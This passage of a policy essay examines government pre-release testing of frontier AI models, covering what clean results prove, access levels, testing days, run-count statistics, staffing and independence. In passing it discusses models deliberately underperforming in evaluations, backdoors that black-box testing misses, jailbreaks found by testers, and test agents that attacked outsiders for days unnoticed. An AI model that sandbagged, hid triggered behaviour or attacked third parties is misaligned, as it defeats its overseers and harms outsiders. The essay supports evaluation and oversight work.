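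Ministers have also passed on results. Liz Kendall's letter about Mythos Preview kept UK AISI's qualification that it was comparing the model with those it had "previously assessed". The letter asked companies to patch their systems, a request the comparison supports. The House of Lords exchange about Mythos and Fable 5 is closer to the use that critics fear. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models, but someone who heard only that would not know whether Anthropic had fixed anything.

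None of these examples shows that a reader felt safer and took a greater risk as a result. Showing that would require asking readers what they took "tested by government" to mean, then tracking what they did. The official position is clear enough and has reached at least some outsiders. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, for instance, reports that UK AISI does not aim to designate any system as definitively safe.

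But AISI has also wanted its work to reassure people. In *Early lessons*, it wrote that the science was too immature for a "certification" function, and a few lines later that independent testing "supports public confidence and safety". The two statements are compatible if the confidence comes from knowing that an independent tester has examined the model and both can and would speak up about problems.

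### The halt to CAISI's publications

In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. The testing continued. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, ABC News reported, and by November the centre had no permanent leader and officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that its findings could be altered or muted to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

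Suppose CAISI tests a model, finds nothing and publishes nothing. If it would also have published nothing after finding a serious hazard, its silence is no evidence either way. The public can still see that the developer released the model after a test. That may be some evidence that the model is safe, depending on whether a bad result would have prevented or changed the release.

Let *s* be the test's sensitivity and *a* the probability that a positive finding leads somebody to fix the hazard or stop the release. If harmless models always reach the public, a hazardous one does so with its hazard intact with probability 1 − *sa*. Seeing the release therefore multiplies the odds of a hazard by

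1 − *sa*

Assuming no false alarms, a published clean result would multiply the odds of a hazard by 1 − *s*, where *s* is the test's sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 90 percent and the 20 percent starting point used earlier, the chance of a hazard falls to 2.4 percent. If the results are secret and the public sees only the release, people learn very little from even an excellent test unless its findings lead to action. The chance falls to 12 percent if half of all positive findings lead to action, but only to 18.5 percent if one in ten does.

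The events of that summer suggest that CAISI's findings had little effect on government decisions. Washington imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. *Transformer* described CAISI as only peripherally involved. Its head reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members decided the outcome. *Transformer*, reporting on closed meetings, wrote cautiously that the evaluations "seem to have had little influence".

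If that account is right, the export controls don't show that CAISI found a hazard in Mythos, and the approval of GPT-5.6 doesn't show that CAISI found none in that model. People will be tempted to make both inferences because they have no report to read.

CAISI's findings may have had more effect on the developers, who could fix a weakness without any government decision, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. The public has little information about this either. *Transformer* found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found none, the developers may have left its findings out, or the findings may have been secret. A system card cannot easily replace a government report, because the developer chooses what goes into it.

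An unpublished result is still useful because officials can use it to warn a power company or the intelligence agencies, and CAISI can tell a developer exactly how it broke in. Some details should stay secret, such as a working method for bypassing a filter or instructions that would help someone grow a pathogen. But the number of attempts, the token budget, the days of access and the smallest gain a test could detect would rarely help an attacker. CAISI published much of this information for DeepSeek V4 Pro about a month before the halt.

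### Whether a weak test is worse than none

A test that misses most hazards can do damage if people drop better precautions because of it. Suppose a test catches 40 percent of dangerous models and developers fix every one it catches. Suppose also that another precaution, such as restricting a new model to vetted users for its first months, would prevent half of the harm. The precaution alone leaves 50 percent of the harm, and adding the test reduces that to 30 percent. But if a clean result persuades a government to abandon the precaution, 60 percent of the harm remains, which is more than if the test had never been run.

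In this simple calculation, replacing the precaution with the test is a mistake whenever *sa* is smaller than the share of harm the precaution prevents. The percentages are invented, and the calculation treats all dangerous models as equally harmful. Real tests are better at catching large hazards, so a test that finds 40 percent of dangerous models might prevent more than 40 percent of the harm. It would prevent less if developers ignored some findings.

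The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of technology, has made some of the sharpest criticisms of government testing. In May 2024, its *Safety first?* concluded that UK AISI's approach was "failing to provide appropriate assurance" that AI systems are safe. One reason was a possible "bait-and-switch", in which UK AISI tests one version and the public receives another. (The faulty configuration that OpenAI gave UK AISI for GPT-5.5 had much the same effect, whatever the cause.) Another was that safety depends on the product and its users. A drug regulator knows roughly who will take a medicine and for what, but testers can learn little from a general model about an app that somebody builds on it.

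The article also called testing "meaningless" without the legal power to block a release. That seems too strong, because developers have repaired weaknesses found by UK AISI and CAISI even though neither body could compel them to. The criticism does hold when a developer declines to make repairs. UK AISI also could not make companies cooperate with testing. The article cited reports that three of the four leading developers had not provided the pre-release access UK AISI had asked for. Joint tests with Anthropic and OpenAI followed later that year, but the companies could have refused.

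For its longer study, *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from developers, testing companies, universities and civil society between January and April 2024. Thirteen of them said that evaluations can indicate that a model is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe. Two described evaluations as "pointless" without enforcement. The study found that results showing potentially significant risks rarely led companies to slow down much, let alone stop. This was a small group speaking about an early period, and tests have improved a good deal since, but they still cannot prove that a model is safe.

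These findings make one version of the displacement charge less likely. If companies seldom change their plans after a bad result, they would probably have released most models without a good result too, so the good result displaced little. One interviewee also claimed that some companies deliberately avoid testing so that nobody can hold them responsible for known flaws. Where that is true, there is no company testing for a weak government test to displace.

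In government, testing could more plausibly take the place of regulation. *Safety first?* notes that Britain and several other countries had chosen to set up safety institutes instead of passing binding rules on advanced AI. A minister facing calls for legislation can point to an institute that already tests the models. It's hard to know whether testing delayed any law, because the same governments might not have passed one even without the tests. A government that wanted to avoid regulation could also have used other arguments, such as cost and competition.

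UK AISI argued in *Early lessons* that outside testers can be useful without certifying anything, because they can check a company's claims, give it specific weaknesses to fix and keep the government informed about how abilities are changing. Kendall's letter about Mythos Preview supports at least the point about keeping the government informed. These benefits come mainly from positive findings and comparisons, so they give no reason to treat a clean result as permission to release.

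The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants testing to continue. It calls evaluations a valuable part of the toolkit and wants governments to invest in them, alongside incident reporting and monitoring after release. Andrew Strait, its associate director, said in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* that "governing AI is about more than just evaluating AI." The dispute is therefore mostly about which decisions officials should base on test results.

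*Under the radar?* ranks three possible uses by how well current tests could support them. The most viable is exploration, where a regulator has no particular suspicion and wants to know what a new system can do. The second is investigation, where a bad result on a targeted test could justify demanding a company's internal records. The least viable is licensing, where a company must pass a test before it may sell a model. Exploration and investigation can work with lower bounds and comparisons. Licensing needs a clean result to be informative, and a compulsory pass mark would make a pass even less informative by giving companies a reason to train their models for the test.

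## The access, time and staff a credible finding needs

A model would pass a licensing test by failing at dangerous tasks, so a pass is informative only if testers know why the model failed. It may have refused, held back or run out of tokens. To find out, testers need access to more than the model's answers, and enough time and staff to follow up on what they see.

### What each kind of access adds

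*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send prompts to the model and read its responses. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations and the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access lets testers read and change all of those calculations. Even for white-box work, testers don't need their own copy of the model, because the developer can offer access through an interface to its own servers.

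| What testers get | Depth | Error it helps to remove | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version without refusal training | Black-box | Recording a refusal as inability | The version may still refuse sometimes |
| Visible reasoning | Black-box | Misreading why the model failed, or why it behaved well | The reasoning may leave out the real cause |
| Filters that testers can switch off | Black-box | Mistaking a strong filter for a weak model | The prompts and tools may still be poor |
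| Log-probabilities | Grey-box | Missing a short answer because it is rare | They help little on long tasks |
| Fine-tuning | Grey-box | Blaming the model for a poor prompt | Testers may lack good examples |
| Activations and gradients | White-box | Missing behaviour that no tested prompt triggers | The methods are largely untried on closed models |

(Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Gradients measure how its output would change if those numbers, or the model's own settings, changed slightly.)

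Black-box access can include a version of the model without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning. METR had both when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still couldn't produce a time horizon it trusted. Charnock and colleagues say the main weakness of black-box testing is that testers can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so the result depends on which ones they think of. Black-box testing has also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

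Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token, including those it didn't choose. If a model would give a certain one-word answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who could only sample answers would need about 3,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, whereas a tester with log-probabilities could find it in one query. This advantage mostly disappears on long tasks such as cyberattacks, which can succeed through many different sequences of commands, because no single probability covers them all.

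Testers most need fine-tuning access when customers can fine-tune the model themselves. Without it, testers would be less well equipped than the people whose misuse they are trying to anticipate.

White-box access might help with the hardest problem, a model that deliberately underperforms. Researchers have had some success detecting this by examining the activations of open models. But Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model, so the argument for using them on frontier models is an extrapolation.

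Testers also benefit from seeing the developer's own test results. If the developer's score is much higher than the government's, the government has probably under-elicited the model, which rerunning its own set-up might never have revealed. A developer can share its results in full or give only a yes-or-no assurance, as OpenAI once did when it told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. Such an assurance is more useful than nothing, but it leaves the developer to decide what counts as a contradiction. Testers with the full reports and transcripts could judge for themselves. They should probably record their own results before reading the developer's, so that neither set influences the other.

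### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine model access with information and time into three Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the level below it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Pre-release version, earlier checkpoints, a version without refusals, visible reasoning, filters on or off | System prompt, tools, broad training topics, assurances about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
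| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control over sampling, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds internal test methods and the settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, custom fine-tuning methods and direct access to the filters | Adds full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Large jumps where the release decision depends on the result |

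At AL1, evaluators can provide "no more than basic assurance", which on the ladder of claims means lower bounds and comparisons with other models. At AL2, they could fine-tune the model as a particular kind of attacker might, and so argue that such an attacker would probably fail. AL3 could add evidence about whether the model deliberately underperformed in tests. No level would let an evaluator say that release is acceptably safe, because that depends on more than the model.

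Charnock and colleagues believe that developers can provide AL2 today, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and existing technical and legal precautions can probably handle the remaining risks. They list cases where developers have already provided parts of AL2, such as fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the scores that safety filters assign. These examples come from several companies and years, so they don't show that any evaluator has had all the parts at once, for 20 business days, before a launch. Charnock and colleagues worked from public documents and acknowledge that the actual access may differ.

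Access, time and staff can't easily replace one another. A month of testing with only black-box access might not reveal a backdoor, and three days would leave testers little time to use white-box access. Charnock and colleagues do allow for some trade-offs. For example, log-probabilities make each query more informative, which partly compensates for a short test.

### Days allowed and days given

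| Rule or test | Time for testing |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | At least 20 business days, as an example |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |
| Claude Sonnet 4, outside evaluators | One week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo and UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo | Three days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, UK AISI on Zero Energy | Four days of testing |
| Mythos 5.1, UK AISI | None before release |

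The Sonnet figures come from Charnock and colleagues. They knew of no developer that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, and the tests in the table were far shorter. By their definition, a test as short as Sonnet 4.5's would not reach even AL1, however good the access was.

The figure of 20 business days comes from the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The code is voluntary, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that it may shape global expectations as a minimum standard. Developers who sign it promise to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues at one point call this a requirement, which slightly overstates it.

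Signatories must also arrange independent external evaluations, with two exceptions. One applies if a signatory can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on "light-weight benchmarks", apart from minor differences, and the developer must know of no reason to expect more risk. Outside evaluators therefore don't have to retest trivial updates. But light-weight tests tend to understate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones, so a model could be exempted because of an under-elicited score and miss the evaluation that might have revealed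 the underestimate. The code requires a wide safety margin for measurement error to guard against this.

US President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The framework covers only models whose cyber capabilities exceed a classified threshold, and the order rules out any mandatory licence. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026).

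Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the American maximum is about equal to the European example of a minimum. A developer could give the government only a week and still cooperate fully with the American framework.

UK AISI has no guaranteed time to test models before release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model, and that similar American organisations had reportedly received access. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. If the launch date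 is fixed, testing by the Americans first leaves the institute less time to test before release.

Access had resumed by October, as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported. The Indian Express quoted the British AI minister saying the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Diario TI reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, 10–13 November, though it may have had the model for longer. OpenAI released the model in mid-November, so there were at most a few days to act on the findings.

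### Two proposed standards

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets out "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, an evaluator who wanted to meet the conditions on access would need to:

1. Specify which characteristics of the system the test is about.
2. Obtain enough technical access to assess those characteristics.
3. Obtain the relevant background, such as the system prompt, information about training, the developer's earlier test results and known vulnerabilities.
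4. Obtain fine-tuning access if users can fine-tune the model.

An evaluator that met these conditions could make a claim about the characteristics named in the first step, with some assurance that a lack of access didn't cause the result. AEF-1 does not specify when each kind of access is necessary, so two evaluators might both claim to meet it after very different tests. It does leave the parties less to negotiate before each test, which saves days when a launch is close.

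The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover more than the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose them for private auditors who would examine a developer's security, internal use of AI and decision-making as well as its products. The levels indicate how much an audit relies on the developer's word:

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor could then claim |
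|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Matches the best current practice, relying heavily on information from the company | This system has these properties, if the company's information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | The company's main safety claims hold up, apart from some that the auditor could not check |
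| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems and processes | The company's safety claims hold up, with few untested assumptions |
| AAL-4 | Investigates deeply enough to rule out significant deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important |

The wording of the claims in the last column is an interpretation, except that Brundage and colleagues say the highest level would rule out significant deception. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, so every auditor has to trust the company to some extent.

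A government's pre-release test would rarely exceed AAL-1. Testers usually can't verify that they have been given the model the developer says they have, or that the developer has shown them all of its worrying results. These limits weaken a clean result when people use it to judge the released product, but they don't weaken a positive finding about the model tested.

### A plan for 59 clean runs

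To show that a new model rarely completes a range like Zero Energy, UK AISI could test it 59 times. If the model failed every run, the zero-failure bound would put its success rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 59 runs would take about 909 hours and cost about $9,900. With ten runs going at once, the institute could finish in four days.

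| Aim | Runs | Run-hours | Computing cost | Days with ten runs at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate below 5%, no successes allowed | 59 | 909 | $9,900 | 4 |
| Success rate below 5%, one success allowed | 93 | 1,432 | $15,600 | 6 |
| Success rate below 1%, no successes allowed | 299 | 4,605 | $50,200 | 19 |
| Under 5% chance that any of an attacker's ten attempts succeeds | 585 | 9,009 | $98,300 | 38 |

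These estimates are probably too low, because Mathur reports medians for successful runs only, and a failed run may continue until it reaches its limit. If failed runs took three times as long and cost three times as much as successful ones, the 59-run plan would take nearly 12 days and cost about $30,000.

A model can also fail the 59-run plan even if its true success rate is well below the limit. With a true rate of 1 percent, it has a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 59 runs, and one success is enough to fail. If the testers allow one success and make 93 runs, the same model passes 76 percent of the time. They have to choose the rule before they start, because they will pass too many models that are over the limit if they add runs only after seeing a success.

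A test in which the model never succeeds offers less protection than 95 percent confidence might suggest. After 59 runs without a success, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the model's success rate is below 5 percent. A rate just under 5 percent would still give an attacker who made 59 attempts about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that an attacker's overall chance of success is below 5 percent, testers need about 58 times as many clean runs as the attacker has attempts, which is why the plan for an attacker with ten attempts needs 585 runs.

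These bounds apply only to the set-up the institute used, including the model version, prompts, tools, token limit and starting position. They also hold only if the runs are independent, and the runs in UK AISI's live internet tests of July 2026 were not.

### Whether labour is the tighter limit

The plan assumes that somebody has already built the range, found good prompts and will read what the model did. The only published figure for any of this work comes from Engadget, which reports that UK AISI took five months to build Zero Energy but doesn't say how many people worked on it. The other figures below are rough estimates.

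| Work | Assumption | Person-weeks (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation on practice tasks | Three people for two weeks | 6 |
| Running the range and fixing faults | Two people for one week | 2 |
| Reading transcripts | Half a day for each of 59 runs | 6 |
| Checking results and writing the report | Three people for one week | 3 |
| **Total if the range already exists** | | **17** |
| Building a new range | Four people for five months | About 87 |

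If each person costs $150,000 a year, 17 person-weeks cost about $49,000, or five times as much as the computing. Even if this estimate is double the true cost, labour would still cost more. Skilled labour therefore probably limits a test like this more than computing does. For much longer tasks, computing could cost more than labour. At Zero Energy's prices, a billion tokens cost about $2,300, so 59 runs of a billion tokens each would cost about $136,000.

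The half-day for each transcript assumes that software picks out the passages worth reading. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so 59 such runs would use 4.3 billion. Someone reading at an ordinary speed would need more than 100 working years to read it all. Much of it is probably repeated material that the model reprocesses at each step, but even 1 percent would take about a year to read. The software may miss things, so the testers should check how often it finds cheating or refusals they already know about.

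The order of the work limits how much extra staff can help. Elicitation has to come before the main runs, and each full-length trial of a new prompt takes most of a day. In 20 business days, a team of four or five could spend two weeks on elicitation, four days on the runs, and the rest reading transcripts and writing the report. Doing the same 17 person-weeks of work in four days would take 21 people, and the main runs alone would fill those four days. This suggests that 20 business days is reasonable for one hazard if the test already exists and nothing surprising happens.

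Longer access helps only if the institute has people free to use it. Charnock and colleagues assume that an evaluator's staffing stays constant, so that more days mean more expert hours, but a government team may have three other models waiting to be tested.

The EU code lists four specified risks, and the three largest developers together might release 18 leading models a year. If each test took 17 person-weeks, testing every model for all four risks would take about 1,200 person-weeks a year, or roughly 27 full-time staff. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and could probably manage that if enough of them had the right skills, but it would also have to keep building new tests. It has built a series of harder cyber ranges since April 2026, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026).

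Better safeguards are good for the public, but they also make every later test of safeguards slower and more expensive. The effort UK AISI's specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak rose 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires "adequate" staffing but sets no minimum number, and it lets developers accept an outside evaluator's own assurance that its staffing is adequate. It does specify qualifications for evaluators, such as a PhD or three years of relevant experience. It also requires elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misusers could achieve. In its rules on theft and sabotage, the code describes a serious non-state threat as equivalent to ten experienced professionals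 working for several months with up to €1 million. Ten people working for three months would put in about 130 person-weeks, compared with the 17 in this plan. If a government is concerned about an attacker of that size, the plan is too small to support a claim that the attacker would fail.

### Independence, publication and repeat tests

Under the EU code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A government institute easily meets the financial requirement because taxpayers fund it. But if it relies on voluntary access, it has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. This has not stopped UK AISI from publishing unflattering findings about models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The British minister who announced the return of access in October still warned that a country relying on someone else's technology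 had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

When an institute loses access to some models, readers may also wrongly assume that the ones it tested are typical. UK AISI's director said the institute could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", which is a sensible use of scarce staff. But if a developer or another government decides which models the institute can test, the institute's published results may leave out some of the most worrying ones.

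A tester also needs some independence from the rest of government. Under the American order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the threshold for dangerous cyber capability and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from the developers, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be better placed to correct technical mistakes than to resist political pressure.

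Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. Developers could correct factual errors in a report but could not influence its conclusions. The public might receive a redacted version, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would see the full report.

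Before a government test starts, the testers and the developer should agree that the testers may publish findings of risk on the same terms as clean results, so that the developer can't block only the unfavorable ones.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds. They would combine periodic deep reviews with new checks after a major release or serious incident, and would monitor fast-changing features continuously. A government institute could do much of this with few resources by rerunning a small, fixed set of tests on the public product each week. A change in the scores would be a reason to repeat the full test.

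Testers need access after launch. Charnock and colleagues read the EU code as requiring developers to give outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their reasoning, for monitoring after release. Testers also need the old version to stay available after a new one replaces it. Otherwise, nobody can reproduce the original result or tell whether the model or the test has changed.

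### Developers' objections

Security is the strongest objection to deeper access. Researchers have used log-probabilities to recover parts of a commercial model's architecture, and an evaluator with the version that never refuses could misuse it or lose control of it. A list of weaknesses in the safeguards would also help an attacker. In July 2026, agents in UK AISI's own tests attacked outsiders for three days before anyone noticed, so the risk is not entirely hypothetical for government testers.

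Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can keep the model on their own servers, limit what each evaluator sees, record what evaluators do, and have them work on site for the most sensitive parts. Other industries already share secrets with auditors in this way. Some newer methods would let evaluators examine a model without seeing its contents, but these are still slow and awkward for large models. The existing precautions seem good enough for AL2. The reply is less convincing for white-box access to the most dangerous models, where even a small chance of theft might outweigh a modest gain in accuracy. A government with secure facilities and vetted staff should be able to meet this objection more easily than a private evaluator.

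Access also takes up developers' time, because their engineers have to set it up and answer questions. Standard terms and a single contact person would reduce this work. Charnock and colleagues add that companies already arrange outside tests that the law doesn't require, so the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks. That inference is weak, because the voluntary tests show only that companies find a few days of limited access worthwhile, which may be why they don't offer more.

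Delay may well matter more to a developer than either, because a month's wait could drive customers to a competitor. It also has a safety downside if the new model has better safeguards than the old one, or if defenders could be using it to repair their software. And if the developer keeps changing the model during those 20 business days, testers may describe a version that nobody will use.

Much of this delay is avoidable if testing starts before the model is finished. Testers can do most of the preparation on an earlier checkpoint, an approach UK AISI considered in 2024, then repeat the most important runs on the final version. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Skadden, 2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A developer can also release the model to a few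 vetted users while testing continues. A fixed testing period for every competitor would remove most of the commercial disadvantage, but the American framework is voluntary, so it can't guarantee one.

Developers could instead rely on outside researchers and rewards for reported flaws after release. This brings in many more people than any institute employs, and they test the real product. But the testing starts after the public has the model, and outsiders without a helpful-only version, which is trained not to refuse requests, can't easily tell what the model could do without its safeguards.

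### Minimum conditions for each claim

The table below combines these conditions with those from the ladder of claims. "Published" means a standard, code or published analysis supports the condition. "Judgement" means the condition is a reasonable inference that no published standard supports.

| Claim | Minimum access | Minimum time and staff | Other conditions | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do at least this | Any access that allows a genuine success | Enough to check the logs and repeat the result | A record of the version, tools and help given | Published for reproducibility, in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*; judgement for the rest |
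| It does more, or less, than a reference model | The same access to both models | Equal elicitation effort on both | Enough runs to detect a difference of a stated size | Published for sample size and statistical power, in the same code; judgement for equal effort |
| It cannot do more than this, for a stated attacker and budget | AL2, including a version without refusals and fine-tuning | At least 20 business days; about 17 person-weeks for one hazard with an existing test, and more for a well-funded attacker | At least 59 clean, independent runs for a 5% limit; elicitation that matches the attacker's; a trial of the test on a model known to have the ability | Published for access, days, elicitation and the arithmetic; estimate only for staff |
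| It will not behave harmfully | AL3, with visible reasoning and activations | More than 20 business days; nobody has established a staffing level | Realistic situations, a known case of misbehaviour to check the grader, and monitoring after release | Published as a proposal for access and time, by Charnock and colleagues; judgement that these would be enough |
| Releasing it is acceptably safe | Access to the final product and its safeguards, and to the company's records at AAL-2 or above | Continuing work, with new tests after major changes | A safety case, a stated limit on acceptable risk and someone accountable for accepting it | Published as a proposal for company-wide audits and repeat reviews, by Brundage and colleagues; judgement for the minimum |
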